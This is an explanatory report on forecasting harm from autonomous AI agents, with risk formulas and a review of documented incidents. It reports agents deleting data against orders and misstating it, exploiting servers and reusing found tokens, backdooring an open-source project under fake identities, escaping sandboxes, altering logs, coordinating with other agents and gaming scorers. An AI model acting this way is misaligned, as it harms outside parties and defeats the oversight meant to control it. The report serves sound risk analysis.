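# Forecasting risks from fast, broadly permissioned autonomous AI agents

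## What is an AI agent, and how is its risk measured?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which chooses and takes a series of actions to complete a task. If a user asks about duplicate entries in a customer database, a chatbot replies with advice, whereas an agent may delete the duplicates. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers, pay invoices and edit records, often at high speed and with wide access to internal systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

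Forecasting the risk from AI agents means estimating how often their actions will go wrong and how much damage will follow. Forecasters borrow long-standing methods from computer security for working out what an account can access, and from banking and engineering for quantifying rare losses. These methods need some adjustment because agents choose how to reach their goals.

### How an agent works

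The model at the centre is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it can change nothing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, call the software around the model its scaffold and its harness. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. The harness turns the model's output into actions: when the output contains a request to run a query, the harness runs it and passes the result back to the model as further text. The model produces another request, and the cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the task ends or something stops it. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to finish. ("Planning" here describes a kind of output. Reid and colleagues are explicit that it implies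 no human-like understanding.)

In the duplicate-entries example, the model first outputs a search for customers who share a name and address, which returns 40 pairs. It then outputs a command to merge them. The database rejects the command and returns an error message, because some of the entries have unpaid orders attached. The model might report the problem, or it might produce a different command that gets around the block. Nobody specified either response beforehand. This flexibility makes agents useful, but it also makes their failures hard to list in advance. Security engineers like to give an account only the access its job needs, a rule they call least privilege. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply this rule to an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict.

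The agent also needs credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) so that other systems will accept its requests. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes two common ways people supply them. Many users lend the agent their own login, which lets it do everything they can do and makes its actions hard to distinguish from theirs. Others give it a long-lived API key, a string of characters that a program uses to access an online service. Such a key often gives access to the whole service, and anyone who obtains it can use it.

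*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and with which step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that the risk to people rises with each transfer of control. Most of the agents whose risks are in dispute are at the top two levels. A coding agent can be at either, depending on how tightly its operator confines the programs it writes.

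### Permission and authorization

A permission is an action that the agent's accounts and tools technically allow it to take. Authorization is what the person or organisation in charge has agreed the agent may do, which can be much narrower than its permissions. An action outside the authorization is overreach, whether or not it causes harm.

In an example from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, so a measure of damage would record none. An analyst should still count the episode, because the same behaviour in a different inbox could destroy something that matters.

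In conventional software, access rules strictly define what an account may do. Agents get much of their authorization in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and does not restrict their tools. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally distinguishes role prompts, which may steer what an agent does, from boundaries that a system can enforce. For example, an agent told to "only read the records" still has permission to delete them if its account does.

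Authorization can also depend on who is asking. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) studies agents that serve many employees and therefore hold wider access than any one of those employees should have. The danger is what computer security calls the confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds authority on behalf of many parties uses it for a party that lacks it. In one scenario, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and company policy requires a verification check before anyone opens the recipient's bank record. One agent runs the check first, finds that verification failed, and refuses. Another opens the policy and the bank record together, then sees the failed verification and refuses. Neither agent makes the payment, but the second has read a record it had no authorization to read. Premature reads of this kind made up 78.3% of the violations recorded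 in cases where the request was unauthorized, so counting only payments and edits would have missed most of those violations.

### Accidents, misuse and catastrophes

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three ways an agent can cause trouble. It can fail, by doing the task badly or harmfully; it can have a vulnerability that lets an attacker take it over; or its user can abuse it for a harmful purpose. In the paper's example of a failure, a user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

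Failures are accidents, while abuse and attacks through vulnerabilities are both misuse. An attack may still look like an accident to the person running the agent. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent working for an innocent user reads them and carries them out.

The distinction matters to a forecaster because accidents and attacks behave differently over time. If the model, tools and tasks stay the same, last month's accident rate is some guide to next month's. Attacks are different because attackers adapt to whatever defence is in place. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, point out that past attacks therefore set no limit on future ones.

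Harms also vary in size by many orders of magnitude. A wrong payment or a deleted folder is an ordinary loss that a firm can expect and budget for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses a far larger harm, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Ordinary losses provide only weak evidence about its likelihood, and a forecast that combines both as "harm from agents" is hard to interpret.

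### What a forecast has to specify

A usable forecast of harm from AI agents specifies the event, the threshold of harm, the period, the number of agents and the conditions they run under. "AI agents will cause serious harm" is too vague to score. A scorable forecast would be that there is a 2% chance that during 2027 at least one of a firm's 1,000 record-editing agents, working without human approval, will damage more than 10,000 records in a single incident.

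California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, shows how much work it takes to specify the first two items. Its text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one involving over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated incidents costing $2 million each would not qualify, despite totaling $2 billion. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The law doesn't need to specify a period or a number of agents, since it defines a duty and makes no prediction, but a forecaster who adopts its threshold has to add both.

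The conditions deserve as much care as the threshold. Bengio and colleagues identify three that affect how severe a loss of control would be: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it is allowed to take. These conditions also apply to smaller harms. *agent-risk* (2026) adds that the analyst should state what records of the agent's behaviour are available and which changes to the system the analysis covers. A forecast made for one model with one set of tools may be of little use after the agent is upgraded.

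### The expected-harm formula

Banks estimate their average credit losses by multiplying three numbers: the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover, and the amount outstanding. A loan of $1,000,000 with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss on default has an expected loss of $8,000. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

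Expected harm is the average loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Blast radius is the most that one failure can reach, measured in units such as records, accounts, machines or dollars. Nagaraj and Lee advise counting everything an agent could reach under attack, including through permissions it doesn't normally use.

Severity depends on the size of the damage and on its reversibility, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo it. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the size of the damage by 1 − ψ, where ψ (psi) is the chance of detecting the problem in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it after detection. With an 80% chance of detection and a 50% chance of repair, ψ is 0.4 and 60% of the damage remains on average. For irreversible harm, the chance of repair is zero, and they conclude that only prevention works.

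The probability of a harmful action grows with the length of the run. Write h for the hazard per action, the probability that a single action starts a harmful sequence, and T for the number of actions. One action is harmless with probability 1 − h. If the actions are independent, all T are harmless with probability (1 − h)^T, so the probability that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − h)^T

With a hazard of one in ten thousand (h = 0.0001), it works out as follows.

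| Actions in the run | Probability of at least one harmful action | Average number of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2 |

Doubling the number of actions, T, less than doubles the probability. If the probability for T actions is P, the probability for twice as many is 1 − (1 − P)², which equals P × (2 − P). The multiplier, 2 − P, is close to two when P is small and falls towards one as P approaches its limit of 100%. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore mistaken when they write that, for small h, doubling T raises the probability "super-linearly", meaning more than proportionally.

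Their larger point still holds after the correction, since a run of 2,000 actions without review is about 18 times as likely to go wrong as a run of 100. Risk could grow faster than the number of actions if the hazard h rose during a run. It might, because Reid and colleagues note that language models can lose track of a task over long contexts and that early errors in a long plan compound. But the formula holds h constant, so an analyst who expects this effect has to add it separately.

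### The records example

A hypothetical firm runs 1,000 agents, each of which makes 100 changes a day to a database of 1,000,000 customer records. One change in a million starts a harmful sequence that damages 100 records, and each damaged record costs $10 to repair.

The agents make 100,000 changes a day, or 36.5 million a year. At a rate of one harmful sequence per million changes, an average of 36.5 start each year, or one every ten days. Each costs $1,000, so the expected loss is $36,500 a year.

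The three-part formula gives the same answer when applied to one run at a time. If each agent's day counts as a run of 100 actions, the probability of a harmful action in a run is almost exactly 0.0001. Multiplying that by a severity of $10 a record and a blast radius of 100 records gives an expected harm of 10 cents per run, or about $36,500 over the firm's 365,000 runs a year. Applying the formula once to the whole year would greatly understate the harm. The probability that at least one harmful sequence starts during the year is practically 100%, so the result would be $1,000, as if the firm could have only one incident.

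The example also shows why a forecast must state the time period and number of agents it covers. With the same hazard per agent, the chance that a harmful sequence starts is about 0.01% for one agent on a given day, 9.5% for the whole firm on a given day, and 95% for the whole firm over 30 days.

Every input here is an assumption, and for real agents the inputs are mostly unknown. Nagaraj and Lee say that their parameters are illustrative and that calibrating them to real deployments remains an open problem. The formula also counts only the harms entered into it, so an unlisted harm (a harm or a path to a harm that is missing from the analysis) adds nothing to the total, however likely it is.

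### Why an average can hide the worst losses

Suppose a second firm has the same database, but the only risk from its agents is a 0.365% chance each year that one of them wipes all 1,000,000 records, at a cost of $10 million. The expected loss is again $36,500 a year.

If the first firm's failures are independent, it has about 25 to 48 incidents a year in 19 years out of 20, and it can treat the cost as a running expense. A common fault, one cause that makes many agents fail together, such as a flaw in the model they share, would break that pattern. Nagaraj and Lee find that adding more agents does not dilute the risk from a common fault. The second firm loses nothing in 273 years out of 274 but may go bankrupt in the other year, so it faces tail risk, the risk from rare losses far larger than the average.

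Analysts therefore look at the whole distribution of losses, as *Belief at Risk* (2026) does for AI agents in finance, and also measure its extreme end. One common measure is a percentile, the loss that a firm does not exceed in, say, 99% of years. The second firm's 99th percentile is zero because its disaster happens in fewer than one year in a hundred, so this measure misses the disaster entirely. Another measure is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of years, which is roughly $54,000 for the first firm and $3.65 million for the second. Nagaraj and Lee base their analysis on expected shortfall.

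Nagaraj and Lee also point out that an analyst who estimates the three factors separately and multiplies their averages can underestimate the average loss. This method works only if the factors vary independently, but an attack makes harmful actions more likely, hampers detection and widens the agent's reach all at once. Suppose an attack hits 3 runs in 100 and multiplies each factor by ten. Each factor then averages 1.27 times its normal value, and the product of the three averages is about twice the normal harm. But the attacked runs cause a thousand times the normal harm, so the true average is about 31 times normal. In their simulation, which used a 3% attack rate and other invented parameters, the true average loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. The loss at the 99.9th percentile was 210 times the average, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of runs.

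Firms are slow to correct these errors through experience. The first firm could check its estimate against a few months of logs. The second would have a 96% chance of getting through ten years without an incident, and a 69% chance even if the true danger were ten times greater. Ten years without an incident would therefore barely help it tell the two cases apart.

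## What have AI agents done wrong so far?

Outsiders know about AI agents' failures mainly from a few dozen published cases, most from 2025 and 2026. Users who lost data posted about some of these, but AI developers and testing organisations reported many more, involving agents they were running themselves. The best-documented cases caused little lasting damage, though sometimes only because one person was alert.

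### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building a web app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent had access to the app's live database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the database. Fortune (2025) reported that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent was not authorized to make changes during the freeze, but it evidently still had the permissions needed to delete the database.

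The agent's output after the deletion included a false statement that the data was gone forever. The Stack noted that Replit's guide describes a rollback feature that returns an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin ran the rollback despite the agent's advice and got the data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes an account that credits Replit with the recovery instead. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a working rollback makes the chance of repair high, but here that chance also depended on somebody doubting the claim that the data was gone.

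In a February 2026 case, the user noticed the problem immediately but could not stop the agent in time. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described in posts on X having asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting. OpenClaw instead began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but the deletions continued until Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent.

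The same set-up had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was much larger, so the agent's software had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the model's length limit, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. A forecast based on the test inbox would have missed this failure.

### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted on other organisations' websites in ways nobody intended. In the best-known case, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account at length. The agent had been told to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected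 web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

On 18 July 2026 the agent reached a page about an unsolved homicide that contained no description of a perpetrator. It filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area.

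Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and alerted the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. No investigator had acted on it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable". Whether the tip counts as overreach is debatable, because Anthropic says the agent should not have submitted the form, but its list of banned actions did not cover this.

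Most of the other cases fit a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence", in which an agent meets a restriction and works around it instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny describes several:

- Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool hosted by a university and could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file it requested, used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server.
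- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map. It used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
- During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee.

Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". They still matter for estimates of blast radius, because the agents picked up tokens that an analyst would have missed by listing only the accounts Anthropic had given them.

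### The attack on an open-source project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

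Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It submitted a malicious code change to a public software project in an attempted supply-chain attack, in which people who install trusted software also install the attacker's code. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

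The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no real-world harm, but AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing it.

AISI's mistakes contributed to agents going out of bounds. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the information they needed.

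AISI researchers later replayed the main episode to find out why it happened (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). During the original run, the model had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated character. The researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated tools that could not affect anything real. With 16 such additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

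A simple mistake about who was real therefore probably doesn't explain the whole episode. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked after stating that an attack would cause harm, although for three of them this pattern was clear only under one wording of the question.

| Case | Time to detection | What limited the damage | Known lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Unclear | Rollback feature | None; data restored |
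| Yue's inbox | Immediate | User went to the computer | Unclear |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | Spam marking | None |
| AISI test | Up to three days | Maintainer's refusal | None found |

Detection took longest in the two automated tests, where nobody was watching the agents live.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a larger set of 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). In each, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

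Each incident gets two scores. The overreach score measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task, and the deception score measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds. In higher tiers it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It ranks overreach by how hard it would be for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably.

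The word "knowingly" makes METR's definition of overreach narrower than the earlier one, which covers any action outside the authorization. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because of a misunderstanding, it has overreached under the earlier definition, but the incident would not belong in METR's catalogue.

Twenty-five of the 44 incidents (57%) involved both overreach and deception. This share is not a reliable estimate of how often overreach comes with deception, because METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Attempts at concealment probably made a case more interesting.

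In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

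### Why the record gives no failure rate

One of AISI's agents invented people to put pressure on a stranger, although AISI never instructed its agents to deceive anyone. This one well-documented case is enough to prove that agents can deceive people without being told to, so a risk analysis can no longer rule that out.

For most published incidents, outsiders can't calculate how often agents fail because they don't know the total number of runs. METR's 44 incidents would be a failure rate of one in a thousand if they came from 44,000 runs, but one in a billion if they came from 44 billion.

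A failure rate can mislead even when the number of runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Those runs were of a difficult hacking challenge with safeguards off and, in some cases, a faulty prompt, so the figure is almost no guide to how often an agent that pays invoices will overreach.

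Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an estimated incident rate depends on which runs an analyst includes. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. A later check of transcripts the search had missed found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found nothing else as severe, which gives one per 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,600 because the wider search included a vast number of transcripts from work where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. The first stage of that search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million.

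The number of failures can also be unclear. AISI's test could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Controlled experiments can measure rates of overreach more directly, because the researchers set the conditions and count every run.

### How the record distorts risk in both directions

Published cases understate how often agents fail. Some failures go unnoticed for months, such as the fourth incident Anthropic found, which dated from January 2026 and came to light no earlier than August. A firm that notices a failure and fixes it has little reason to announce it. Anthropic's large share of METR's public cases may therefore reflect its openness as much as its models' behaviour. After the Philadelphia disclosure, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, argued that such voluntary reports show the need for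 independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

The cases that do become public are often the most striking, and repetition can exaggerate them. Many people know the Replit incident as an agent destroying a company's database, although the data was recovered. The Straits Times, carrying an AFP report, listed the White House among the organisations affected by Anthropic's agents, but Anthropic had written only that it briefed the White House. News reports about the Philadelphia tip drew on the same few statements from Anthropic and the police, so they are not independent evidence.

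The public record can make agent failures seem both rarer and more often severe than they are. Suppose agents cause 1,000 minor failures and 10 severe ones in a year, and the public learns of 1% of the minor failures and 80% of the severe ones. The public record then contains 10 minor failures and 8 severe ones. Anyone who takes it as complete will underestimate the number of failures by a factor of 56 and think that 44% of failures are severe, when the true share is 1%.

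Test results are also biased, in a direction that is harder to predict. Testers often remove safeguards and set very hard tasks to find out what a model can do, which makes failures more likely than in ordinary use. But a model may also behave better when its reasoning identifies a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally did not attack when their reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation of their alignment. They think this may partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better in the replays. Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 justified attacking by reasoning that its target was simulated.

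The record is most useful to an analyst as a list of failure types to include in a forecast and a minimum count of how often they have happened. It cannot supply the hazard per action in the expected-harm formula.

### What reporting laws will add

Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of event:

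- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

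New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026.

These duties should make it harder for developers to keep the most serious incidents secret. The fourth Californian category could also cover near misses, including some of the deceptive behaviour that METR now has to collect from voluntary publications. But none of the four cases described above appears to meet California's definition. They injured nobody, and in AISI's test the agent deceived a software maintainer, not its developer. The duty to report also falls only on developers of models, so a firm whose agent damages its own customer records doesn't have to report it, and most ordinary losses will go unrecorded.

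A deadline that starts at discovery also does little about slow detection. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day limit but missed a 72-hour one. The 72 days before that discovery would not have counted under California's rule.

The public will see less than regulators do, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. An annual total of serious incidents would still help forecasters spot a trend, but to calculate a rate they would also need the number of agent runs, which SB 53 does not require developers to report.

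## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

The incidents described so far involved one agent or a few. In July 2026, about 700 agents running in OpenAI's own tests took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to attack it. The agents copied private code and data and obtained credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets.

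Both companies have published reconstructions of the attack. The fullest is OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed the agents' messages and written reasoning in an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

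### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was instructed to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, which gave them time to look for other ways to pass.

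About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous ones, to see the models' full ability. The tests also ran without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products, the second model that reviews risky actions, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

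That left the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as the main protection. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. OpenAI later found that adding its standard product software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often OpenAI's commercial agents would compromise infrastructure.

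### From the first messages to the attack

The warning signs began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the internal software service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

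On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the software service knocked it offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage had not understood the significance of the message board.

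A new board appeared on 8 July. The agents bypassed the isolation meant to keep them offline and apart from one another, and altered some records of their own actions.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that it found online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent confidential data |
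| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, source unknown |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out the correct flags for their tasks and could have submitted them for full marks. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

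In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents were looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that learning about the scorer was the more important motive, because many agents already treated their tasks as impossible in their reasoning.

The transcripts are also evidence against simple confusion as an explanation. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join; one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". A second agent hesitated over the same concern, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not reliably distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

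### How large it was

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, a rough total of the kind most published incidents lack. If the total was at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. The 3.5% figure would badly mislead anyone forecasting the behaviour of agents that can contact one another.

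Hugging Face counted the attackers' actions from its logs. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The replay begins in a third party's sandbox, which the agents used as a base, so it includes some actions from before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The daily totals, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, were 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds.

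### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model was behind it. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually take.

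OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. The alert two days later concerned agents inside OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster the same day. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The reply came nine days after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face and four days after the company made the attack public.

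OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". On that account, the alert would have come by early on 10 July, within about 37 hours of the first message on the new board.

This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident will overstate how well it would have worked at the time. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the responders had traced the activity to the right test and let it continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within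 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Actual and possible harm

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They also took a 731 MB private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public datasets.

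Elastic, a security software company, reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to test challenges, held in five datasets. That count excludes Hugging Face's own code and credentials, so it does not measure everything the agents reached. Hugging Face also checked its published software packages and found them clean.

Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and had used two of those accounts only to read data. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their base. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

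Much of the cost came from the clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its systems, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say what share it rebuilt. OpenAI had to rebuild a research cluster and paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a dollar figure for the losses.

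The harm could have been far greater. Many developers download models and code from Hugging Face, so an attacker who secretly altered a popular file could also reach the systems of developers who downloaded it. The agents changed one private code repository and proposed an update to it, but the update never went into use. They also started a program with high privileges in one cluster connected to Hugging Face's systems, and another program in a second cluster.

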